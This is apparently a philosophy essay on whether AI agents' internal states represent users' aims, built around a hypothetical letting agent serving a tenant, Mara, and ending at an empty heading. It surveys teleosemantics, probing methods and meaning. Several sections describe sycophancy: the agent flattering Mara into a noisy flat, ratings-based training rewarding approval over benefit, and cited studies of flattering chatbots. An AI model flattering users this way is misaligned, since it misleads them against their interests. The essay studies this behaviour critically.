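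However, a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Agents also get their goals from a user's prompt, but this seems no great obstacle for a representative, who is supposed to take on someone else's aims. Many agents start each session without any memory of the previous one, though this objection is weaker for agents that keep notes on their users, as Mara's might.

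They sketch two replies to the problem of instability. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Mara would then have had a series of agents instead of one, and the agent that learned about her night shifts might not be the one that wrote to the landlord. Or perhaps the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. If that is right, Mara's agent wanted her approval all along.

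Goldstein and Levinstein expect faster progress from philosophers who, like Fodor and Dretske, identify beliefs with internal states, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model. Researchers could find out exactly which words activate S and what S causes. But they could still disagree about whether S misrepresented the flat beside the school, because that depends on what S is for.

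## Does training or use fix what a model's states represent?

Many philosophers look to a system's training to decide what a state such as S is for. Developers score a model's output on many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's settings slightly in whichever direction would have raised the score. A state that carries useful information raises the score, so the adjustments tend to preserve it. The state then exists partly because it carried that information. Philosophers call a function that comes from such a history *etiological*, from the Greek word for cause.

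The rival answer is that S's function is whatever it contributes to the job people now give the agent. The two answers agree when training rewards a system for exactly what people later want from it. They may differ for Mara's agent, because developers often train a system on what users like and then offer it as something that helps users.

### Can a model that has only read text represent flats?

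Training on text seems a poor way to give a model states that represent the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this difficulty in 1990 for older AI programs, which worked with symbols. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition she looks up contains only more characters she can't read, so she never learns what any of them stand for.

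Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models face a version of the same problem. A language model turns each piece of text into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and computes with these lists. The problem is whether any of these vectors is about dogs or only about the word "dog".

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a story by Bender and Koller (2020) about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on neighbouring islands. It learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both of them itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave out this failure, because current models often give plausible answers to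 such questions. In their version the castaways might never notice the change, so good answers can't show that the octopus's messages have meaning independent of the castaways' interpretation.

To consider whether sensory data would fix what a model's states represent, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But like a language model, it would still be predicting data that people had produced. Connecting a word with an image links two internal states, but doesn't explain how either is about footballs. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière treat this as a difference of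 degree.

They call the missing link between a representation and the thing it is about *referential grounding*. Researchers also use "grounding" for links from a word to sensory images, to other words, to a database, or to what a conversation partner understands. None of these links alone provides referential grounding, because each connects a representation to other representations.

The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. A state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to what it refers to, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

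Text can satisfy the condition on information indirectly. People write about floods because there are floods, so a model that learns from their writing has a causal link to floods through those people. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments. But they accept that a model's complete dependence on human intermediaries makes it substantially different from an animal.

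Their main argument about selection concerns *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Fine-tuning is partly meant to make answers more accurate. If training rewards true answers, the reward for answering "Canberra" depends on which city is the capital of Australia. Training preserves a state that helps the model answer correctly because that state carries information about capitals, and the state therefore acquires the function of carrying that information.

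They suggest more tentatively that learning to predict text is sometimes enough. In a board game, which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, so training that rewards good predictions favours states that track the board, as Othello-GPT's seem to. This is most plausible where strict rules govern what comes next, which isn't the case for what letting agents write about flats.

On this account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A language model that sends commands to a robot's separate controller doesn't gain new content just because the robot moves. But Coelho Mollo and Millière regard some newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, as more interesting cases, because their training connects what they perceive and do with whether an action succeeds. By the same reasoning, Mara's agent would more plausibly have states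 about flats if developers had adjusted it according to how tenants fared in them.

### Representing the world or representing what people believe

The fine-tuning argument works best when rewards depend on the truth, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback they depend on what people prefer. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark down the answer "Canberra".

If raters judged 1,000 answers about capitals and their own beliefs were right in 950 cases, a state that tracked the real capitals would lead to the answer they wanted 950 times, while one that tracked their beliefs would do so all 1,000 times. So if the model can tell truth from popular belief, training favours the state that tracks belief. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that states of a model trained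 only on text represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, whose ancestors survived by feeding and fleeing. Training instead selects language models for producing adequate language. In his view, their only connection with the world comes through human raters. A frog that keeps missing flies will starve regardless of anyone's judgment, but a chatbot that makes a mistake can still be rated highly if its raters make the same mistake.

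Coelho Mollo has raised similar doubts in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a talk listed under his name in the programme of ESPP (2026), a European philosophy and psychology conference. He thinks the best theories of representation are unlikely to apply to current AI systems without changes. Adapting them would require showing that training preserved states because of how the world is, and not only because of how people represent it. He also considers an entirely new theory for AI systems, but it might turn out to be an adapted version of the old ones, or be so different that it casts doubt on using cognitive science's methods to study AI.

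The worry is serious, but it doesn't show that a state always represents the rater's belief instead of the world. In the 950 cases where the raters were right, they mostly held their beliefs because the cities really were capitals. The facts about the cities therefore help explain the beliefs, which explain the ratings and so the reward. Asking which of these the model's state represents is much like asking whether a frog represents food or small black things, a question on which supporters of teleosemantics already disagreed.

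The answer probably varies from state to state. If a computer runs a model's code and rewards the model when the code passes a test, the reward depends on what the code does, not on a rater's opinion of it. There is a fairly good case that the resulting states represent what the code does. The case that a state represents tenants' interests is much weaker if the state developed because tenants gave five stars to a message they had read a minute earlier.

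### What a component does for the people who use the system

Iwan Williams thinks that philosophers have moved too quickly from animals to AI systems. His talk *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, listed by ESPP, starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts. People make and use them for their own purposes, so those purposes may help determine what the systems' parts are for.

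On Williams's account, an AI system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. If a company offers a chatbot for answering factual questions, answering them is one of its functions, even if training only rewarded it for predicting text. A component's function is what it does to contribute to the system's function. For example, a state that helps the chatbot answer questions about capitals by carrying information about them has the function of carrying that information.

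Hurshman (2024), to whom Williams replies, argues that the components of opaque neural networks cannot get functions from people's intentions. A carpenter who fits a hinge to a door knows what it is for, but nobody fitted S, and nobody had any belief about what it did until the engineers went looking.

Williams answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater, partly because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known about these structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. Williams holds that forming the structures was therefore a function of the minerals. In the same way, people's purposes for an AI system could give functions to parts that its engineers know nothing about.

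This is a good reply to the claim that intentions can give functions only to parts that someone has thought about. The example separates purpose from history less well, because Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe partly because earlier harbour walls had lasted, so the minerals also had something like a history of selection. A cleaner case would be the first batch, which a builder mixed by luck and poured into the sea. People will disagree about whether its minerals had the function of forming plates or the builder was just lucky.

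On a rival view of artefacts, a use gives an artefact its proper function only if that use helped to shape the artefact. A dictionary can be used to raise a computer screen, but that isn't its proper function. On this view, someone who uses a text predictor to answer questions gives it only a makeshift function, which can't determine what its states represent, whereas Williams needs current use to matter more than that.

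He sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI systems. One is that the account must be normative, which means it must distinguish what a component does from what it is supposed to do. Some philosophers identify a part's function with its causal role in the whole. On that view, a part that stops playing its role has a different role, and nothing has gone wrong. Deployment functions avoid this result because people want the system to behave in a certain way, so a part that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning.

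The account must also allow for misrepresentation. If a component has the deployment function of carrying information about something and fails to do so, it misrepresents. Williams accepts that etiological functions meet both requirements.

He thinks only deployment functions meet his remaining requirement, that functions be relevant to what researchers are trying to explain. People who study the internals of AI models want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build systems that serve people better. They mostly care how a component contributes to the tasks people now use the model for, regardless of what training rewarded.

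That seems right about correcting bad behaviour, because people's current purposes determine what counts as bad. It is less convincing about predicting failures. An engineer who learns that training kept a state because of its effect on ratings has good reason to expect failures whenever a user wants to hear something false. So a state's history may be a better guide than people's purposes to when an agent will fail.

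### When the agent flatters Mara

Mara writes to her agent, "I've decided on the flat by the school. I'll soon get used to the children, won't I?" The agent has an internal state, T, that becomes active when it considers a draft reply and leads it to send that reply. Developers trained the agent on users' ratings. T becomes active for a draft saying that most people adjust within a week and that balconies like this one are rare. Mara gives the reply five stars. She then sleeps badly for a year, which is against her interest in both senses.

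If training determines what a state represents, T probably represents what the user will approve, as S did when the developer adjusted the agent to tenants' clicks. T was accurate about this reply, so the flattery harmed Mara even though T did not misrepresent anything.

If deployment determines content, the result can differ. The firm offers the agent to help tenants find homes that suit them. If T helps by indicating which replies serve the user, its indication was wrong here, and the flattery involved misrepresentation. This contrast is an inference from the two theories, and supporters of either might dispute it.

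Researchers call chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

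Ratings can also favour answers that do the user no good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, sycophantic answers left participants more convinced they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it, yet participants rated those answers higher.

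These findings make it likely that some training rewards approval at the expense of benefit, but they don't show what any internal state represents. A model might have one state that accurately represents what would be good for a user and another that represents what would please her, and act on the second. Similarly, a doctor might know that his patient should stop drinking but tell her what she hopes to hear. His advice would be bad even though he understood her condition correctly.

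The deployment view also doesn't make T's response an error as easily as it first seems to. A cook uses an oven thermometer to help her serve meat that is done, and it helps by indicating the oven's temperature. If a thick joint is still raw after an hour at the right temperature, the thermometer hasn't misrepresented anything. T may likewise help the agent serve users by indicating their approval, since users often approve of what is good for them. T would then have correctly indicated Mara's approval, and the fault would lie with the rest of the agent for relying on her approval when it was a bad guide to what was good for her.

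Defending the claim that T misrepresented Mara's interest requires looking at what the rest of the agent does with T. If the agent weighs T against separate states about her working hours and the school's timetable, T is more like the thermometer. If the agent sends a reply whenever T is active, T is more like the cook's judgement that the meat is done, and the case for saying T was wrong is stronger.

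On Williams's definition, a component has the function of doing something only if doing it contributes to the system's function. If an agent always flatters, and none of its states has ever helped anyone by indicating what was good for them, then none of its states has the function of indicating this, and none can misrepresent by failing to do so. Such an agent may therefore not represent Mara's interest at all, whereas one that usually serves her may misrepresent it when it flatters her.

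### Whose purposes, and which history?

Mara uses the agent to find a home where she can sleep. The firm may deploy it mainly to keep her subscribed. Williams's definition includes people who design, deploy *or* use a system, so the agent seems to have both functions. If so, T's response to the flattering draft was correct for the firm's purpose and possibly wrong for Mara's. The firm's divided loyalty already made it hard to hold anyone to account, and it also makes it hard to say what the agent got wrong.

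Some publicans keep the bar clock ten minutes fast so that customers will leave on time. The clock does what the publican wants, but only because customers take it to show the correct time. This seems a good reason to say that the clock represents the time, and does so wrongly. Likewise, flattery keeps Mara subscribing only if she takes it for honest advice, so there is some reason to judge the advice by her purpose.

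But Mara reads the advice and never sees T, so the comparison with the clock doesn't settle what T represents. A supporter of deployment functions could say that T has two contents, one for each purpose, or that there is no fact about which of the two it has. An engineer could work with two contents by saying that T was right about approval and wrong about benefit. But then nobody could say whether T misrepresented anything without first saying whose purposes count.

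Deployment functions also seem to let people change what a state is about without changing the system. Suppose the firm advertises its agent on Monday as a way to find "a home you'll love" and on Tuesday as a way to find "the home that's right for you". It would be absurd if T's content changed for this reason alone. Williams can reply that a new slogan doesn't give the agent a new purpose. His definition also requires a component to make an actual contribution, so a firm can't give a state any content it likes by announcing what the state is for.

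A sincere change of purpose is harder to dismiss. A new owner buys the firm on Tuesday and wants to serve tenants, but hasn't yet changed the software. T responds to the same drafts as on Monday and has the same effects. If T was accurate on Monday and is now mistaken, the difference in content explains nothing about the agent's behaviour, which hasn't changed. The difference does reflect the new owner's standard for the agent, so someone who wants content mainly for judging success may accept the result. The etiological view has a milder version of the problem. Two identical networks could have states with different contents because they were trained differently, but a later change of purpose can't alter how a network was trained.

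Training history doesn't always settle what a state represents either. If raters nearly always rewarded the replies that would help the tenant, their ratings don't determine whether T's function was to indicate approval or benefit. T might also represent neither. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it possible that models have alien content, so T might track some mixture of warmth, agreement and length that tends to get high ratings and has no ordinary name.

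Different stages of training can also favour the same state for different reasons. T may have developed because it helped a model predict enthusiastic replies in text, and survived fine-tuning because it won high ratings. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly. A biologist who asks what a bird's wing feathers are for usually wants to know what has preserved them recently. Applied to models, that approach would give priority to the last stage of training, but that stage explains little about why T is there if it hardly affected T.

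Mara's agent also has no single history. One company may have trained its language model, while the letting firm wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to listings and email. The agent also keeps a file of notes about her. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such systems may need a modular account, in which different components get their content in different ways. A note that reads "client sleeps from nine to four" may be only a week old, and training never selected it. It gets its content from the words in it, or from how the agent uses it to filter listings.

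## How can one test whether a model represents a user's aims?

An engineer can easily check whether the note "client sleeps from nine to four" affects what Mara's agent does. She changes it to "client sleeps from midnight to seven", runs the search again and sees whether the agent picks different flats. But the agent may also have information about Mara in its language model's activations, which are thousands of numbers for each piece of text the model reads. The engineer can't read these numbers as she can the note, so she has to work out whether any of them are about Mara.

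### Is there anything to find?

An agent could in principle choose flats from a *look-up table*, a stored list that pairs each input with an output. It wouldn't need a state about Mara's sleep. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models don't always work this way. A table can return only what is already in it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. If a model does well on inputs unlike any in its training data, a look-up table can't explain its success.

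Yetman relies on two experiments. Li and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT on games that left out a quarter of the possible games, then tested it on ordinary games, which included many positions it could not have seen in training. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a version trained on the full range of games. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random. Since the model might have memorised real colour codes, they also changed every pair in a way that preserved the relations between the colours. The model did about as well, at 36%.

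The writer Ted Chiang has compared language models to a blurry copy of all the text on the web, which might explain why their answers look new. Yetman replies that compressing text in a way that helps with later predictions is one way of forming representations, so the comparison is not an alternative to the view that models have them.

Yetman sees no other serious candidate and so concludes that representations partly drive the behaviour of these models. The experiments make a plain table very unlikely in these cases, but there are other possibilities besides tables and representations, as one of Yetman's own examples shows. Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school, which she has never done from where she is. If she gets there, she may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or known that taking every second right turn leads to the school. Mara's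 agent could likewise do well with tenants it has never met by following the rule "if the message mentions nights, avoid schools". Yetman accepts that behaviour alone never proves that a system has a representation, and that researchers therefore have to look inside the system.

### What a test has to show

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions that many philosophers accept into tests. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

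- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property in a particular case.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. One of her examples is a language model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. To evaluate that explanation, researchers need to know what it means for the model to represent a word's part of speech, and to represent it incorrectly.

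Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a model has something like beliefs. They are looking for a state that marks statements of any kind as true or false, including "Mara sleeps by day". They propose four criteria, which a state can meet to different degrees:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
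- Coherence: it is consistent, works for logical combinations of statements, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

Accuracy and use correspond closely to Harding's criteria of information and use. Herrmann and Levinstein think a separate criterion of misrepresentation would be redundant, because a state that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. Yetman leaves misrepresentation out for a different reason. In a comparison with Harding, *Representation in large language models* argues that whether a representation is right or wrong doesn't by itself explain anything. For example, someone who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost.

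That is true of maps, but Harding's test for misrepresentation accounts for it because the test involves correcting a wrong state and observing how the rest of the system responds. This test also matters most to Mara, because without it nobody can tell whether her agent was wrong about her or had no state about her.

### Reading the feature

Suppose the engineer is looking for the feature "this user sleeps by day". She collects the agent's conversations with 1,000 tenants who have kept sleep diaries, half of whom sleep by day, and records the activations just before the agent chooses flats. She then trains a probe on 800 of the conversations and tests it on the other 200. A probe is a small program that predicts a fact from activations alone.

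The probe should be simple because a powerful one might work out the answer itself from traces of the input, as Goldstein and Levinstein warned about Othello-GPT. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but a clever friend's success doesn't show that I could have followed them. If the engineer's probe does no better than guessing, that is only weak evidence against the feature, since another probe might succeed.

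She then gives the same kind of probe a *control task*, in which the labels mean nothing. For example, she labels each occupation "red" or "blue" at random, so that all bakers are red and all nurses are blue. The probe can get these right only by memorising them. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, lists a measure called selectivity, which compares a probe's performance on the real task and on a control task. If the probe learns red and blue as easily as it learns sleeping hours, its success on sleeping hours may only show that it memorises well.

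Even a selective probe may be picking up something trivial. If a tenant writes that she works nights, the agent's activations are bound to preserve some trace of her words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes comparing a probe's score with a *floor*, the score that a program can reach from some simple part of the input, and a *ceiling*, the best score that anything could reach from the whole input. The useful figure is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

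(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a program that only counts words in the tenants' messages gets their sleeping hours right 88% of the time, while the best possible program with access to the whole conversation gets 96%. A probe that scores 90% closes (90 − 88) / (96 − 88), or a quarter, of the gap. Counting phrases like "night shift" could account for most of the probe's accuracy. A score of 88% would give the engineer no evidence that the agent had worked out anything beyond the words.

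The ceiling also matters when she compares different groups of tenants. Garg trained models to combine the results of several studies, and found that a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe covered about four-fifths of the distance to the ceiling both times, so the lower score does not by itself show that the models' internal states had become worse. Similarly, a probe for sleeping hours will do worse on tenants who write two-line messages, because their messages reveal less.

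### Changing the feature

A probe can find information that the agent doesn't use. To check whether the agent uses it, the engineer alters the activations and observes how the agent behaves. Harding's test begins by removing the information. The engineer changes the activations until probes for sleep assign about equal probability to a tenant sleeping by day or at night, while the readings of probes for other properties, such as the tenant's budget, barely change.

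If an agent was using some information, removing it should make the agent do worse in the way one would expect from losing that information. Harding gives the example of a model continuing "the man with the children", which puts 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular and the model then puts 50% on each word, it was probably using that information. If it puts 99% on "was" instead, its output may be worse, but that is no evidence that it was keeping track of singular and plural.

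For a tenant like Mara, the engineer would expect the agent to stop preferring the flat above the bars to the flat by the school. If she pushes the activations all the way to "sleeps at night", the agent should prefer the flat by the school and might suggest a viewing at eleven in the morning. If its choices don't change, that is evidence against the agent using the representation. If it starts to ignore the tenant's budget, the engineer has probably disturbed something else. She should also push the activations equally far in random directions, because if those changes have the same effect, the effect has nothing to do with sleep.

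An agent may be using a feature even if changing that feature has no effect. Yetman imagines a house set alight by a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Either one alone would have burned it down, so preventing the other would not have saved the house. An agent may likewise hold the same information in two places, so that changing it in one place has no effect.

A large effect from an intervention can also be misleading. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When they fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks that features like this appear to meet all the conditions for representation. But forcing a state far beyond its normal range mainly shows how that state can affect the output, and is weaker evidence of what it does in normal use.

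The engineer also has to separate sleeping by day from working at night, which usually go together. She could test the probe on a nurse who works night shifts but sleeps in the evening before work, and on a retired man who has never been able to fall asleep before dawn. If the probe reads "day" for the nurse and "night" for the retired man, the state probably represents working at night. Harding accepts that if researchers can't change the information about one property without changing the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

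### Finding the mistakes

Many researchers look for a network state that is active if and only if some feature is present. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explains how this approach brings back the disjunction problem. If a network mistakes a cow at night for a horse, a researcher who relies on correlations may decide that its state for horses means "horse or cow at night", or that the state has several unrelated meanings. Methods that are better at finding a label to fit every case will therefore hide more of the network's mistakes.

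One speaker suggests looking at what training selected the state for, which brings back the disputes about function. A commenter suggests a more practical test, checking what the network predicts next. Suppose the network sees a cow at night. If it confidently predicts that a torch would reveal a horse, it was wrong. If it gives equal chances to brown fur and to black and white patches, the state may mean "horse or cow at night".

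The engineer can use this idea for tenants whose state reads "sleeps by day" although their diaries show that they sleep at night. If the agent tells couriers not to ring at noon and turns down flats near schools, it is wrongly treating these tenants as asleep at noon. If it only mentions night buses, the state may be a correct record of their shifts. The commenter's test doesn't need any history, but the agent must have enough tasks to reveal its predictions.

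Harding's own test is to correct the state. Mara's agent chose the flat by the school, so the engineer goes back to that moment and reads the state. Suppose it reads "sleeps at night". She changes it to "sleeps by day", leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the agent again. If the agent now picks the street with the bars, it had misrepresented Mara and the mistake led to the bad choice. If it still picks the flat by the school, something else caused the bad choice. For example, the agent may have represented her hours correctly but passed only the word "quiet" to a search filter.

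A wrong answer is poor evidence that the model's internal representation is wrong. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes and questions to find out what models inferred about the age, gender, race and socioeconomic status of users who had introduced themselves. When the user was a child, OLMo and Llama models miscalculated the year of birth, and the scoring rules counted the child as a teenager. The models may have represented the child's age correctly and failed at the subtraction.

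### What happens when researchers change a model's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the most direct experiment on users, though it is now dated. The researchers looked for a "user model" in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation, they added a sentence that began "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained simple probes on the chatbot's activations at the end of that sentence. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

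They then pushed the activations towards opposite values, such as "older adult" and "adolescent", while the chatbot answered 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 was used to match the two answers to each question with the two kinds of user. It got 80% to 93% of the pairs right, compared with about 50% for guessing, so changing the activations affected the answers roughly as predicted.

Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's own last message, without the added sentence. These probes read the attributes slightly less accurately, at 91% to 96%, but changing the activations in the directions they found led to more correct matches, for 93% to 100% of the pairs. So the direction that best reveals a feature may not be the one that most influences the answer. A likely reason is that the added sentence makes the model process the user's age, which it may not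 do while answering her question.

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that LLaMa2Chat used something related to these attributes. It is less clear that the changes affected nothing else. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. A changed view of the user would explain cheaper suggestions, but it is harder to see how it would explain a new false claim about flights.

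The probes' high scores also need to be compared with how well the user's attribute can be inferred from the text alone. The conversations were written to reflect that attribute, and GPT-4 could recover the assigned label from the text for 88% of conversations about age, 93% about gender and 95% about socioeconomic status. The probes scored 98%, 94% and 97%. Chen and colleagues point out that the probes' accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggests that they weren't just reading the raw text. But the comparison with GPT-4, though rough, suggests that the probes' scores are little evidence of anything beyond what the text reveals. Garg re-examined four influential claims about what language models represent, including one about users' demographics, and found that the text largely explained the evidence for some but not for others.

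More recent work suggests that a probe labelled "user's gender" may mostly detect writing style. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested a model on 1,034 prompts, each in two versions that differed in a feature of language associated with gender, and signed with women's or men's names. Probes could tell the two styles apart more than 96% of the time through most of the network, but could tell women's names from men's at most 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a probe may therefore classify a woman as a man if she writes in the style associated with men.

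### A feature may go unused or have the wrong name

Whether a model uses a feature can change from one moment to the next. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the model can choose one without using the board state. A probe could still read the board from later layers. If every flat on Mara's list is silent all day, the agent doesn't need her sleeping hours to choose between them. The engineer should therefore test the agent on choices that depend on those hours.

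Othello-GPT also illustrates how human labels can differ from the categories a model uses. Li and colleagues looked for black, white and empty squares, and only their more complex probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine", "yours" and empty squares instead, and a simple probe worked. When they switched a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit. The model seems to sort the pieces by whose turn it is, rather than by color as people watching a game do.

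Suppose Mara's agent sorts tenants by whether they can answer the phone in office hours. For most of the engineer's 1,000 tenants, this matches whether they sleep at night, so her probe does well and she labels the state "sleeps by day". But the state also groups schoolteachers with Mara, so the agent spends weeks finding a teacher a flat that is silent on weekday mornings, when the teacher is never at home. The engineer could easily understand what the state tracks if she thought of it, so this error can happen even when the state isn't alien.

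Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria can show that a probe has been mislabeled. In earlier work, they examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model believed a statement. On a set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably learned one of the many properties that correlated with truth in the original statements, such as being easy to verify online.

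The engineer can try the same with her feature. It should give the same reading for "I sleep from nine to four" and "I'm never awake at noon", and the opposite reading for "I don't sleep during the day any more". It should also work when the agent is arranging deliveries or a gym membership, not only when it is choosing flats. If it fails, she has found something narrower than its label suggests. But a lack of uniformity may partly reflect her methods. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better tools might find one system where current probes find several.

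### From a user's habits to her aims

Age, gender and sleeping hours are not aims, and neither Chen and colleagues nor *Reading Between the Prompts* nor *It's How You Ask* looked for what users were trying to bring about. Ruan and colleagues came closer when they told models to infer a user's mistaken beliefs about a task, but they judged the models' answers, so their results don't show whether any internal state was about the user.

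A test for aims needs users who have the same habits but want different things. Suppose Mara and Jonas both sleep by day and both ask for "somewhere quiet". Mara wants quiet so that she can sleep. Jonas can sleep through anything, but he wants quiet in the evening, when he records audiobooks at home. A probe for "sleeps by day" gives the same reading for both, even if it has passed every other test, while a probe for their aims should give different readings.

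If the agent has a state that represents Mara's aim, changing that state to represent Jonas's aim should alter many of the agent's choices together. The agent should stop asking about the school, start asking about the bars, and give more weight to the living room walls than to the bedroom window. If it stops asking about the school and nothing else changes, the engineer has probably found a rule about schools rather than a representation of Mara's aim.

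Even a state that passes this test might be an order to the agent rather than a description of Mara. Yetman's conditions cover only states that describe how things are. A rule such as "take every second right turn" doesn't count, because it carries no information. The same might be true of a state that amounts to "find a flat that is silent from nine to four".

The engineer could separate the two by giving the agent a task other than helping Mara get what she wants. For example, she could ask it to predict which of two flats Mara would choose if Mara were looking by herself. If changing the state alters this prediction as well as the search, that is evidence that the state is about what Mara wants. If it alters only the search, the state is more likely to be an instruction.

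## Do an AI system's outputs mean anything, and does speaking for someone depend on it?

A landlord is asking £950 a month for a flat that would suit Mara. Her AI agent emails him, "My client will take it at 900 a month." He reads this as he would any email in English, agrees, and turns away another applicant. Mara didn't dictate the sentence, and nobody at the firm that runs the agent has seen it. On the view Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the sentence has no meaning, and the landlord has acted on a string of characters that only looks like a message.

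### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Their argument has two premises:

- An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes.
- Language models don't have those attitudes.

The case for requiring intentions starts from ambiguity. In one example, a woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," thinking she is looking at the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false, although her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, which is stuck there. They conclude that what she said depends on her intention. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses. The word "tall" raises it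 too, since a boy of 130 cm is tall for a five-year-old but not for a human being.

To cover unambiguous words, they argue that sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves. Infinitely many possible languages could use the same marks, so a speaker has to pick out the conventions of one of them. A British English speaker who says "There is something in the boot" may mean part of a car, while a Canadian English speaker means footwear. The speaker need not think about any of this consciously. On their account, she *implicitly* intends to say something if she says it because she thinks it is so.

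Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their claim that models lack even implicit intentions on how models work. Before a model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, short strings of characters that often aren't words, and gives each one a number. They argue that this loses information about which strings are meaningful, and that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. The same kind of network can process brain scans or proteins, so nothing in it marks its data as language. Developers train the model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

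The point about "bat" applies only at the start of the process. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a modern network replaces each word's initial vector with one that depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different vectors in texts about rivers and finance. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite evidence that models distinguish fine shades of word meaning in this way.

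This weakens the argument on its own terms. Suppose a model has one state for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and the state for the animal leads it to write "bat". That comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as an implicit intention. They could reply that both states are only about other tokens, but their argument would then depend on whether training can give a model states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it sometimes can.

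### Can a model borrow its meanings?

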